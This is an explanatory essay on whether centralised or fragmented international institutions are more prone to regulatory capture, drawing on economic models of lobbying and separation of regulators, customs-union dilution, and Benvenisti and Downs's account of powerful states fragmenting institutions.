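# Are Centralised or Fragmented International Institutions More Vulnerable to Regulatory Capture?

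## What capture means and how international institutions are organised

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest, usually the regulated industry, repeatedly shifts a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own through its own efforts. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying national agencies, mostly in the United States. Capture can also occur in bodies where governments make rules together, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the World Health Organization (WHO). There, it bears on the long-standing question of whether one institution should hold authority over an issue or many should share it.

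*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives two opposing arguments about capture. Centralisation may make lobbying cheaper "by providing a single locus of influence". But powerful actors could also capture a collection of parallel institutions, because they "are better positioned than smaller parties to send representatives to every forum", meaning every body that makes international rules, standards or assessments. Cihon and colleagues hedge both claims and give no measurements for either. Their only example is corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic.

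Each argument yields a testable prediction. If the single-target argument is right, merging several bodies into one, with nothing else changed, should reduce what an industry must spend to obtain a given rule and shift decisions in its favour. Splitting a body should have the opposite effect. The attendance argument rests on the fact that every forum has an attendance cost, meaning what an actor must spend on staff, travel and expertise to take part. If this argument is right, poorer participants should drop out first as forums multiply, and large firms and rich states should make up a growing share of those who remain. Separate evidence would be needed to show that decisions then shift towards the interests of the remaining participants.

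Both claims could be true at once. Suppose a consumer group can afford to attend two forums and a trade association can afford ten. They would face each other if there were only one forum, but if there were ten, the association would pay ten times as much and meet no opposition in eight. Whether the public would be better or worse off with ten depends on how much protection the consumer group's presence gave.

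### What counts as capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and designed and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the government's power to coerce, which firms lack, to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Control of entry is usually worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share. Stigler treated politics as a market in which political parties supply regulation in return for votes and resources. The public pays but rarely resists, because each voter loses little and would have to spend time and money to find out how much.

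Stigler's main test concerned American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana went further, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The pattern is consistent with influence by farmers as well as railroads. The word "capture" came from elsewhere. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

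Later scholars objected to how easily this kind of reasoning finds its culprit. Stigler held that one should deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects. But every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore proposed a stricter standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should:

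- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture is hard to meet. They think the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they found proof of industry action and intent hard to find. They accepted that their standard may miss real cases, but judged that finding capture where there is none is the more common error.

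The standard also distinguishes capture from lobbying and corruption. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, whereas capture is a sustained result. Lobbying can fail, and it can improve a rule by giving the regulator accurate information. Corruption usually involves an illegal exchange, such as a bribe, but capture can happen without anyone breaking the law. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that the illegal purchase of American regulators is the exception. Unspoken bargains, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a job in the industry, are more typical, as are cases in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does.

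Many writers use the word more loosely, so their counts may include cases that don't meet the three-part standard. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing about environmental regulation, define capture as the quest for excessive influence, so an unsuccessful attempt would qualify. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports 249 cases that fit "capture patterns" in 100 articles published around four AI policy events. Its most common categories include the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". A company that promotes such a narrative is seeking influence, but the three-part standard also requires that policy shifted as a result and that the shift harmed a public interest.

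The public interest is harder to define internationally. Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests using the intent of enacted statutes as a working measure of it. International bodies have no legislature above them, so the nearest substitute is the stated aims of a founding treaty, and these often conflict.

### Capture through information, and capture through stricter rules

In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017), the legal scholar Ayelet Berman distinguishes two routes to capture in international standard-setting, both usually legal. Information capture arises because the regulator depends on the industry for knowledge, and this dependence grows as products become more complex and change faster. Representational capture arises because the regulator hears mainly from one side.

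The attendance argument is in effect a theory of representational capture. A lopsided attendance list shows that the risk exists, but not by itself that any decision changed. Information capture can occur whether there is one forum or many. Cihon and colleagues note that fragmented bodies must each hire their own machine learning specialists, who are scarce. Any body that cannot will rely more on what companies tell it, even if attendance is balanced.

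Capture does not always make rules laxer. Carpenter and Moss distinguish "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement, from the older worry about barriers to entry, in which established firms welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford. They think corrosive capture is now more common. Still, even rules that do some good can favour large firms if compliance is expensive. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of work by Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

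An international example is the International Conference on Harmonization, in which drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan write standards jointly with the associations of companies that make patented drugs. The standards were meant for new medicines, but regulators also apply them to generic copies. According to Berman, experts consider this scientifically unjustified, and the cost falls on a poorer sector that was not represented when the standards were written. The standards have also discouraged non-commercial work on drugs for neglected tropical diseases. Berman allows that this last effect may be unintended, in which case it is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The example still shows why a rule's strictness is a poor guide to whose interest it serves.

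### How an international institution differs from a national regulator

A national regulator usually makes binding decisions under a statute, and courts can overturn them. In a typical international institution, member states decide by vote or consensus. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares their documents, runs their meetings and often convenes expert committees. Industry associations and campaign groups may hold observer status, which lets them attend and speak but not vote.

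Industry can work through any of these channels. It can persuade a government to adopt its position, which the national delegation then represents. It can also supply the experts and data that the secretariat relies on, or register an association as an observer. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which develops international food standards, admits only states as members and does not formally distinguish between commercial and public-interest observers. Berman reports that industry groups vastly outnumber public-interest groups among these observers.

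The United Nations has similar rules. They developed around public-interest associations such as Amnesty International, but many of the bodies that now use them are trade associations whose main purpose is to lobby, according to Durkee's *International Lobbying Law* (2018). Consultative status at the UN gives a body entry to meetings with officials, information meant for non-governmental organisations, and chances to lobby informally, according to a University of Washington account of Durkee's research. Durkee's *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International Organizations* (2017) puts the number of bodies with this status at about 4,600, of which 10 per cent report business and industry as a field of activity. The true share is probably higher, because the bodies describe themselves.

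International institutions also lack many of the defences that protect national agencies. Moss and Carpenter argue that American regulation is fairly well protected by judicial review, public notice and comment on draft rules, cost-benefit review by a separate office, and press scrutiny. Berman finds that transnational bodies are largely free of the legal constraints used to manage capture nationally. Evidence from national regulators should therefore be applied to international ones with some caution.

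The captor of an international institution might also be a powerful state rather than a firm. International standards generally take effect when national regulators or companies adopt them, and many adopt standards they had no part in writing. A small group of rich countries can therefore write a rule to suit its own industries and see it applied in poorer countries. It may then be hard to tell whether a firm or a powerful state has captured the institution, since the state's delegation may be promoting the firm's position.

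### One institution or many

A centralised institution is a single body with authority over most of an issue. Fragmentation is the degree to which authority is spread across several bodies that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Fields vary in how centralised they are. Cihon and colleagues described world trade as highly, though not entirely, centralised under the WTO. They placed environmental policy towards the fragmented end of the scale, with authority spread over hundreds of treaties, none of which had to defer to the UN Environment Programme when mandates conflicted.

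Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules, so the WTO, a central body, shaped policy outside its own field. Among environmental treaties, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they spare the ozone layer, even though they are potent greenhouse gases. A later amendment resolved this contradiction.

The usual name for a fragmented arrangement is a regime complex, in which several overlapping institutions govern one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, regard the lack of hierarchy as the essential feature. Within a country, a court or legislature can usually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails, but there is often no agreed way to do this internationally, and a decision in one body can undo a decision in another.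 They also doubt that full centralisation is possible for most modern problems, because any new umbrella institution would overlap with existing bodies. Even the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a rare attempt at a comprehensive treaty, left the management of fish stocks partly to other bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year debate turned from the ideal of coherence to the reality of fragmentation.

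Where several forums exist, actors can engage in forum shopping, which means picking the one most likely to give the result they want. Forum shifting means moving an issue to another forum, or creating a new one for it, after a defeat or in fear of one. Rich states moved intellectual property between UN bodies and then to the WTO. Campaigners and sympathetic states also used forum shifting when they took the landmine ban out of a slow UN weapons forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. Forum shifting is therefore open to more than one side, even if it is easier for those with resources.

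### Four meanings of "vulnerable"

An institution's vulnerability to capture depends on how likely capture is, how much damage it does, who gains from it, and how easily others can undo it. An arrangement may do well on one of these and badly on another.

The likelihood of capture depends heavily on what the special interest needs. Suppose an industry has an independent one-in-five chance of capturing each of five forums. Its chance of capturing all five is about 3 in 10,000, while its chance of capturing at least one is about 67 per cent. Fragmentation protects the public against a firm that wants to prevent any strict rule from emerging anywhere, because that firm may have to win in every forum. The single-target argument works best in this case. A firm that only needs one respectable body to endorse a permissive standard benefits from having more forums to try. Alter and Raustiala describe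 how governments exploit this second situation by complying with an obligation under one institution and citing it as the reason they cannot meet the demands of another.

Moss and Carpenter use a simple formula to assess the damage from capture. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some threshold *η*. Capture is strong if it pushes the net value below that threshold, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and weak if the regulation still meets it. They suspect that most real capture is weak. The same loss *C* may therefore be tolerable in an institution whose rules do a great deal of good, but not in one whose rules do little. However, a central body handles many issues at once, so *C* may be larger if it is captured. Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralised system fails to the same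 extent only if all of its parts fail together.

The single-target argument is mainly about how firms gain, while the attendance argument covers both firms and powerful states. Alter and Raustiala report that regime complexes tend to favour wealthy states, which can send several delegations and hire expensive lawyers. They also cite scholars who think that experts, international civil servants and non-state groups gain more freedom to act. A reform that reduces firms' influence could therefore increase that of powerful states, or the reverse.

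Intuition is least helpful in judging which structure makes a bad decision easier to reverse. A central institution has only one rulebook to correct, but it can be slow to change. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. In a regime complex, the losers can take a bad decision to another forum. But once a rule is established in several institutions, each with its own members and priorities, it becomes very hard to revise, and even harder to determine who should answer for it.

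## Economic models of lobbying one regulator or several

Splitting one forum into several changes how many forums an industry must win and who has the resources to oppose it in each. A small calculation shows how much each change matters. Economists' models of why regulators give in to lobbying lead to different conclusions about which structure is safer from capture.

### An illustration with five forums

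The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose industry has a 0.3 chance of capturing a forum that public-interest groups also attend, and so a 0.3 chance of getting its way when there is one central forum. Now suppose governments replace the central forum with five that decide independently of one another.

If industry needs only one of the five to endorse a permissive standard, it fails only by losing everywhere. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, so industry succeeds with probability 0.83. If it needs all five to keep out a strict rule, its chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. It might also need three, for example if national regulators follow whatever most forums recommend. Its chance is then the sum of the chances of winning exactly three, exactly four and all five:

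10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.16

Attendance costs change these figures. Let the public-interest side afford only two forums, and let the chance of capture rise to 0.6 in the three that it misses. Industry now loses everywhere with probability 0.7² × 0.4³, or 0.03, and wins everywhere with probability 0.3² × 0.6³, or 0.02. It can win at least three forums in several ways:

- all three unopposed forums and neither of the others (0.106);
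- at least two unopposed forums and exactly one of the others (0.272);
- at least one unopposed forum and both of the others (0.084).

These add up to 0.46.

| Forums industry needs | Public-interest side attends all five | Public-interest side attends two |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| At least three | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| All five | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Whether five forums are more vulnerable to capture than one therefore depends on how their decisions combine and who can afford to attend. If industry needs to win in only one forum, five are more vulnerable than one regardless of who attends; if it needs to win in all five, they are much less vulnerable. If it needs a majority, the result depends on attendance. The chance of capture is 0.16 when both sides attend all five forums and 0.46 when the public-interest side can afford to attend only two, compared with 0.3 for a single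 forum. In the latter case, five forums are more vulnerable than one once the chance of capture in each unattended forum exceeds about 0.45.

This comparison assumes that the central forum is no easier to capture than any of the five. Supporters of the single-target argument would dispute that, since an industry that can spend its whole budget in one place should have a better chance of capturing it. If that chance rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the five poorly attended forums would again be slightly safer when industry needs a majority of them.

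Real forums are also unlikely to decide independently. The same trade association may supply data to all five, the same experts may sit on several committees, and one forum may copy another's rule. If all five always reach the same result, and both sides attend them all, industry's chance of success is 0.3 whether it needs to win one forum or all five. Fragmentation then only raises everyone's attendance costs.

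In an intermediate case, a common influence decides the outcome in all five forums together half the time, and the forums decide independently the other half. With both sides attending everywhere, industry's chance falls from 0.83 to 0.57 if it needs to win in only one forum and rises from 0.16 to 0.23 if it needs three. If it needs all five, its chance rises from 0.002 to 0.15, about sixty times as high. Requiring industry to win in every forum therefore gives much less protection when the forums' decisions are linked.

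### Dividing what regulators know

The example takes the chance of capture as given. That chance depends on what a regulator could sell to an industry, such as its silence. Separation of regulators means dividing the oversight of one industry among several regulators, each with part of the task or the information. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed how this can reduce what each regulator has to sell.

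The argument starts with a firm that knows something the government does not, such as its true costs. A government that cannot tell a low-cost firm from a high-cost one must allow prices or payments high enough for the high-cost firm to survive. A low-cost firm keeps the difference, which economists call an information rent. To reduce this rent, the government appoints a regulator to investigate the firm.

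Sometimes the regulator discovers the truth, and an honest report would then cost the firm its rent. Both can gain from a side contract, a private deal in which the regulator claims to have found nothing and the firm gives it something in return, such as a bribe or a later job. To prevent such deals, the government has to reward the regulator for an honest report at least as generously as the firm would for hiding the truth, so the threat of capture is expensive even if no deal takes place.

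Dividing information between regulators lowers the price of their silence. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain in *The Public Management of Risk* that the "Chinese walls" between regulators in Laffont and Martimort's model leave each one bargaining with the firm under uncertainty, which makes side deals less effective.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a firm has two secrets. Keeping just one is worth $10 million to it, and keeping both is worth $14 million. A single regulator who discovers both could ask for up to $14 million to stay silent. Now suppose that two regulators each discover a different secret, and neither knows what the other has found or will report. If the other secret stays hidden, a regulator's silence adds only $4 million to the firm's profits, so a regulator who wants to be sure that the firm will accept can ask for no more than $4 million. The two regulators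 together can collect $8 million, so the government can buy honest reports for $8 million instead of $14 million.

The result depends on several assumptions. The most technical is that regulators make only "safe" offers, Laffont and Martimort's term for offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator who expected the other secret to come out might gamble and ask for $10 million, and the result does not cover that case. The regulators must also not share what they know, because two who pooled their knowledge could bargain as one and ask for $14 million again. Finally, the model takes each regulator's ability to investigate as given. If splitting an agency left two halves each too small to do the job, the firm might keep its secrets without paying anyone.

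These assumptions fit a country with a working legislature better than a regime complex. In the model, a single government designs both regulators, rewards them and acts on their reports, and the firm cannot avoid either one. Most international forums have no such authority above them, and a firm that dislikes one forum may be able to use another. It is also hard to keep forums separate when the same national officials and trade associations move between them. The argument applies more easily to a division of tasks within one international system, such as between a body that assesses risks and another that checks compliance, if the same member states oversee both.

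Hiriart and colleagues give a different argument for that kind of division. They model a firm that can cause an accident with more damage than it can pay for. One monitor may inspect the firm's precautions before any accident, and another may investigate afterwards. Both try to find out whether the firm took care, and the firm may try to bribe either of them.

If one agency both inspects a firm and later investigates its accidents, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, which helps because large payments are disproportionately hard to make or hide. If the jobs are split between two agencies, the firm and the inspector risk having an investigator expose both the negligence and the bribe. This makes deals harder to strike and bribery cheaper to prevent, so the government can afford to investigate more often. Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its Department of Transport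 both set safety standards and investigated crashes until concern about its closeness to the industry led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

Separation can also make things worse. In a 1993 model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials control the same firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, which leads to excessive bribery. Hiriart and colleagues find this plausible where institutions are weak, but object that Shleifer and Vishny fix the sum at stake in advance and ignore what a government might do in response.

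Even honest regulators can interfere with each other's work. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that dividing power between two regulators reduces the firm's information rent but also reduces efficiency. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) finds that regulators monitor a firm more closely but set it more lenient cost targets when they do not fully coordinate.

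The amount of lobbying may depend on whether there is one regulator or several. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, consider two monopolies whose products can replace each other, as gas and electricity often can. Each firm spends money to persuade its regulator to give more weight to its profits. This resembles most lobbying of international bodies more closely than bribery does.

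A single regulator of gas and electricity knows that extra gas makes electricity less valuable, so when it allows the gas company to sell more, it allows the electricity company to sell less. Each firm's lobbying therefore hurts the other, and both spend too much on it. Separate regulators ignore the effect on the other market, which reduces lobbying but produces badly matched policies. Fiocco and Scarpa find that separation is still better overall if the two products are close enough substitutes. If regulators knew the firms' true costs, the firms would have no rents to lobby for and a single regulator would do better.

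Fiocco and Scarpa add in a footnote that one agency could get the same benefit by creating two divisions, each responsible for one market and disregarding the other. An institution can therefore have centralised membership and legal authority and still divide the tasks that would otherwise attract lobbying.

### Local and central government

The models of separation divide the oversight of a firm or an industry, whereas a federal state divides territory. The presumption that local governments are easier to capture than national ones goes back to James Madison and the *Federalist Papers* of 1787. Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) examines the logic of this presumption with a model of two parties competing for votes.

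Voters in the model are poor, middle-income or rich. Some are politically aware and vote partly according to how each party's policies would affect them, while campaign spending sways the rest. Rich voters are at least as likely to be aware as middle-income voters, who are more likely to be aware than the poor. Only the rich have a lobby, and some of them free-ride, benefiting from it without paying. The lobby offers each party campaign money in return for favourable policies.

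A party that wants to win then behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The weight on each rich voter is

*α* + *ℓχG*

where *α* is the share of the rich who are aware, *ℓ* is the share who pay for the lobby, *χ* is the effectiveness of campaign spending, and *G* is the party's chance of winning. Campaign spending is more effective when more voters are unaware. The weight on each poor or middle-income voter is simply the share of that class who are aware.

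If everyone is aware, *χ* is zero and all voters count equally. If, say, 90 per cent of the rich and 40 per cent of the poor are aware, a rich voter counts for more than twice as much as a poor one before the lobby has spent anything.

Local and national elections produce identical policies if four conditions hold:

- districts are alike and swing together;
- the party with a national majority governs alone;
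- voters are equally aware at both levels;
- the rich are equally well organised at both levels.

Relaxing the last two assumptions can support Madison's view. Voters may know more about national politics because the media cover it more. The rich may also organise less well across a whole country, where they are more numerous and more varied. Either difference makes local governments easier to capture.

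Electoral competition can make either local or national government harder to capture. If each district has its own unpredictable swings in the vote, the dominant party is less sure of winning a local election than a national one, so the lobby has less reason to fund it locally and local capture falls. But national government is harder to capture when half the districts strongly prefer one party and half strongly prefer the other, because the national contest is close while the lobby can back the likely winner in each one-sided local contest.

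Campaign spending can also make national government more vulnerable to capture than local government. In a national election, a party can move its funds to the districts where the most voters are uninformed and money buys the most support, so each contribution is worth more to it. If extra spending never becomes less effective, the national government is as captured as the most captured local government. If it does become less effective, national capture falls between the highest and lowest local levels, so decentralising would increase capture in the most unequal districts and reduce it in the more equal ones.

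Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory alone could not show which level of government is more prone to capture, because the answer depends on the setting. They called for researchers to measure capture case by case. Later work on regulators that governments split or merged has supplied some of this evidence.

In the model, the lobby has influence only because its money pays for campaigns that sway unaware voters. International institutions have no voters, so the model as written has no mechanism for capturing them. Governments that send delegates to an international forum may face elections at home, but a dispute over a technical standard is unlikely to decide one.

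Awareness reasonably corresponds to how closely ministries, journalists and campaign groups watch a forum. If one prominent institution attracts more attention than ten obscure ones, the model's logic favours centralisation. But a prominent institution may do its most important work in committees that few outsiders follow.

The cohesion of interest groups carries over more directly to the international level. Madison assumed that large groups are harder to organise, but an industry with only a few multinational firms may be as cohesive across the world as within one country. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc founded by Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, provides some evidence. Schiff and Winters (2003), in the World Bank book *Regional Integration and Development*, report a study of 27 industries in which the more concentrated ones obtained higher common tariffs on imports from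 outside the bloc. The tariffs also mainly reflected the preferences of Brazil, which accounted for at least 70 per cent of the bloc's production in each industry. Both firms and a powerful state may therefore have shaped these centrally set tariffs.

International institutions have no close counterpart to electoral competition, since no opposition party is waiting to replace a secretariat. The nearest equivalent may be power-sharing. *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*, a longer version of Bardhan and Mookherjee's paper, finds that coalition government and proportional representation limit capture at the national level. An international body that decides by consensus shares power even more widely, but consensus also lets an industry that wants no rule block one by capturing a single government.

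Each local government in the model rules its own district, so capturing one mainly harms the people who live there. But forums in a regime complex deal with the same issue for overlapping groups of countries, so a permissive rule in one can undermine a strict rule in another. The model also has no equivalent of forum shopping, or of powerful states creating new forums on purpose.

### Whether a lobby weighs less in a larger union

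A customs union is a closer parallel to an international institution. Its members remove tariffs on each other's goods and agree on a common tariff against everyone else, so a common body makes decisions that each government once made alone. De Melo, Panagariya and Rodrik (1993), in *The new regionalism*, argued that such integration can make decisions less sensitive to harmful factional interests, especially if members design the common institutions well. They called the mechanism the preference-dilution effect, in which a lobby with a lot of influence over its own government has less over a body that must consider every member's welfare.

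Costa Lima, Moreira and Verdier (2012), in *Centralized Decision Making Against Informed Lobbying*, give the argument a simple mathematical form. A policymaker values both public welfare and money from lobbies, and *λ* is the weight on public welfare relative to money. In one version of the model, the public's ideal policy is *α*, the lobby's is *θ*, and the loss to each grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. A government that faces one lobby then chooses

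*p* = (*θ* + *λα*) / (1 + *λ*)

which is a weighted average of what the lobby and the public want.

Suppose that *λ* is 1, the public's ideal is 0 and the lobby's is 10. A government acting alone chooses 5. In a union of ten such countries where only this one lobby is active, the common policymaker weighs the lobby against ten publics and chooses 10/11, or about 0.9. Total harm to the public falls by about two-thirds, although nine countries that previously had no distortion now have a small one.

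Dilution depends on the lobbies differing. If all ten countries had the same lobby, the union would choose 5, as each government would on its own. Costa Lima and colleagues make the same point for two countries, and add that a common policy has its own drawback when the publics want different things.

In a second version of their model, where lobbies always want more of a policy, dilution outweighs this cost only if the range of possible lobby strengths exceeds √6 × *λ* times the gap between the two publics' ideal policies. The more a policymaker cares about public welfare, the larger *λ* is and the weaker the case for centralising as a defence against lobbies.

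Hidden information strengthens the case for a common policymaker in this model. Suppose each lobby knows how strongly it wants the policy but not how strongly the other does. The common policymaker learns about each lobby from its offer and can use that knowledge when bargaining with the other. Each lobby must give up more to get the policymaker to reveal what it has learned, so each asks for less. The common policy falls from 4 to 3.5 when *λ* is 1, both publics' ideals are 0, both lobbies' ideals are 8 and the highest possible ideal is 10. Separate governments do not gain this advantage because each faces only one lobby.

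This is compatible with Laffont and Martimort's model, in which hidden information favours separation, because the two models describe different situations. Laffont and Martimort study one firm that faces several regulators, as when a company wants to hide a safety problem from its inspectors. A regulator can sell what it knows about the firm to the firm itself. Costa Lima and colleagues study several lobbies that face one policymaker, as when national industries press for a common tariff. The policymaker can use knowledge of one lobby against another.

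Lobbies in a customs union also have a reason to spend less, because a common tariff can protect producers in every member country and each national lobby would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. An earlier paper, *Lobbying and Information Transmission in Customs Unions* (Costa Lima, Moreira and Verdier, 2009), lists this free-riding alongside dilution. Schiff and Winters give the example of a lobby in Senegal that does not want to spend its money protecting producers in Togo.

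One reply to the dilution argument is that lobbies can merge across borders. Schiff and Winters point out in the World Bank book that the argument assumes divided lobbies face a united government, when the reality may be the opposite. Suppose that farmers and manufacturers have roughly equal influence in each country before a union forms. Farmers across the union can cooperate if they produce the same things, while manufacturers may compete with each other if they produce different things. The union could then protect agriculture even though none of its members did before.

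In the ten-country example, a lobby that persuaded nine sister industries to join would move the common policy from 0.9 back to 5, and that policy would apply in ten countries instead of one. A federation that collects dues from all its members also reduces free-riding. *Cross-border lobbying in preferential trading agreements* presents a model in which lobbying across borders also increases domestic lobbying and always raises a customs union's common tariff.

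Lobbyists in Europe did move to the centre. Schiff and Winters report that Brussels had 300 lobbying organisations in 1970 and about 3,000 in 1990. By 1998 the city had 13,000 professional lobbyists, nearly one for every member of the European Commission's staff. These numbers show that industry thought the central body worth lobbying, but they don't measure how often the lobbying succeeded.

Magee and Lee made one of the few attempts to measure the effect on policy, using tariffs in France and Italy between 1968 and 1983. Average tariffs fell from 15 to 7.5 per cent, mainly because rich countries were opening their markets. Pressure from industries that had lost business to other members or had become more concentrated added 1.7 percentage points to tariffs, while dilution and the rapid growth of some industries together took away 1.1. Dilution therefore seems to have lowered tariffs, but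 not by enough to cancel the new pressure.

A union's governments may also be divided. Schiff and Winters compare the problem to four people who agree before ordering to split a restaurant bill. Each orders more than usual because the others will pay most of the cost. Similarly, a government may press for protection of any product for which its share of the union's output exceeds its share of the union's economy. If governments also value consensus, the easiest deal protects nearly everything, even if all of them would have preferred no protection.

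A government that opposes protection may still vote for it for fear of being left out. If three members each make a different type of steel, one that expects the others to win protection for theirs will vote for the measure on condition that it covers its own. In 1995 the EU's Council of Ministers passed 92 of its 94 common trade decisions unanimously, although trade policy usually takes from some members and gives to others. Schiff and Winters see this as a sign that governments were making such bargains. Dilution works only if someone at the centre weighs the cost to everyone, and a central institution made up of national delegations may have nobody who does this.

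The models also differ in their assumptions about whether lobbies want the same thing. Costa Lima and colleagues assume they do, and cite Bordignon, Colombo and Galmarini, who found that centralisation is better when lobbies' interests conflict and decentralisation when they agree. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, reach a similar result for international agreements on regulation.

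Maggi and Ossa distinguish product standards, which govern the goods themselves, from process standards, which govern how firms make them. If a country relaxes its safety standard for toys, every company that sells toys there can benefit, including foreign ones, so producers in different countries tend to favour the change. If a country relaxes its pollution limits for toy factories, its own producers gain an advantage over foreign rivals, who would therefore prefer strict limits.

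Maggi and Ossa find that, if producers' lobbies are strong enough, agreements on product standards lead to excessive deregulation and reduce welfare, while agreements on process standards tighten rules and increase welfare. An international forum could therefore be a good place to set pollution limits for toy factories but a bad place to set safety standards for toys.

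## The claim that powerful states fragment institutions on purpose

The economic models take the number of institutions as given, but governments choose it, and powerful governments have the most influence over it. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued that powerful states keep international institutions fragmented because it preserves their dominance. If they are right, fragmentation could be a result of capture by states as well as a possible cause of capture by firms.

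### Four strategies and three effects

Benvenisti and Downs disagreed with two common views. Practising lawyers feared that more international courts would mean inconsistent rulings, while many academics thought overlap was harmless or even a healthy form of competition. Benvenisti and Downs thought both groups underestimated the harm to weaker states. They attributed four strategies to powerful states, particularly the United States:

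- making many narrow agreements, each on one subject, instead of a few broad ones;
- negotiating them at one-off or infrequent meetings;
- avoiding officials and judges with significant power to make policy, or tightly limiting that power where some is unavoidable;
- moving to another forum, or creating one, when the first becomes too responsive to weaker states.

These strategies make it harder for weaker states to form coalitions. Weaker states are more numerous and more varied than powerful ones, so they seldom all want the same thing. Domestic groups in that position often trade votes in the legislature (logrolling). Trading votes requires a forum that handles many subjects, but few international bodies do.

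Suppose 150 states meet in one assembly where any measure needs 76 votes. Forty poor states want cheaper medicines, another 40 want fishing rights, another 40 want help with new technology, and 30 rich states oppose all three measures. No group can pass its own measure alone, but any two can pass both of theirs by voting for each other's. If each subject had its own forum instead, the fishing states could still vote for cheaper medicines, but they would have to trust the states that want medicines to vote for fishing rights at a different meeting, perhaps years later. If the forums met only once, there might be no chance to return the vote.

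Votes can achieve less than the example implies, because few international bodies can bind a state that refuses to sign. In practice, a coalition gives weaker states a stronger bargaining position but not the power to legislate.

Fragmentation is also hard to undo. According to Benvenisti and Downs, unclear boundaries and overlapping authority greatly increase the effort international legal bodies need to put the system back in order. Powerful states can also threaten to leave any forum that refuses their demands, a threat that is less effective when a weaker state makes it.

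Finally, fragmentation obscures responsibility. A piecemeal system looks accidental, so powerful states escape blame for faults that they did most to create. Benvenisti and Downs added in a working paper that this makes these states less accountable at home as well as abroad.

### Evidence of intent

The third effect makes the theory hard to test. If fragmentation hides the intentions behind it, a lack of visible planning is not evidence against a plan. But inferring a plan from who benefits would repeat the mistake that Carpenter and Moss found in early work on capture.

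Benvenisti and Downs accepted that the first international institutions were narrow mostly by accident. The Allied powers created them to handle separate problems that arose at different times, and drew on the expertise of national ministries that each covered one subject. But Western governments also wanted to shield the main economic institutions from other states and from the new United Nations. The UN Charter required specialised agencies, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to coordinate through the UN's Economic and Social Council. Citing the historian Paul Kennedy, Benvenisti and Downs wrote that the great powers did nothing to help the agencies coordinate because they did not want the Economic and Social Council to rival the Security Council.

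Inaction is weak evidence of a plan, since governments with no interest in coordination would also have done nothing. Powerful states can also dominate a central institution if they write its voting rules, as in the Security Council, where the five permanent members have held vetoes since 1945.

There is clearer evidence that American policymakers valued having a choice of forums. *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (Drezner, 2007) quotes Richard Haass, a senior State Department official, describing the Bush administration's approach as "a la carte multilateralism", meaning that it would join some agreements and not others. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama recommended a world of overlapping institutions partly because it would let the United States "forum shop". Neither statement shows that the United States created the overlap for this purpose.

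Financial regulation is a more concrete case. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the rich countries of the G7 moved decisions from the IMF, where they already had great influence, to a new, smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. They then had the IMF check whether other countries followed the standards the forum recommended. This closely fits the fourth strategy, except that the IMF had not obviously become too responsive to weaker states.

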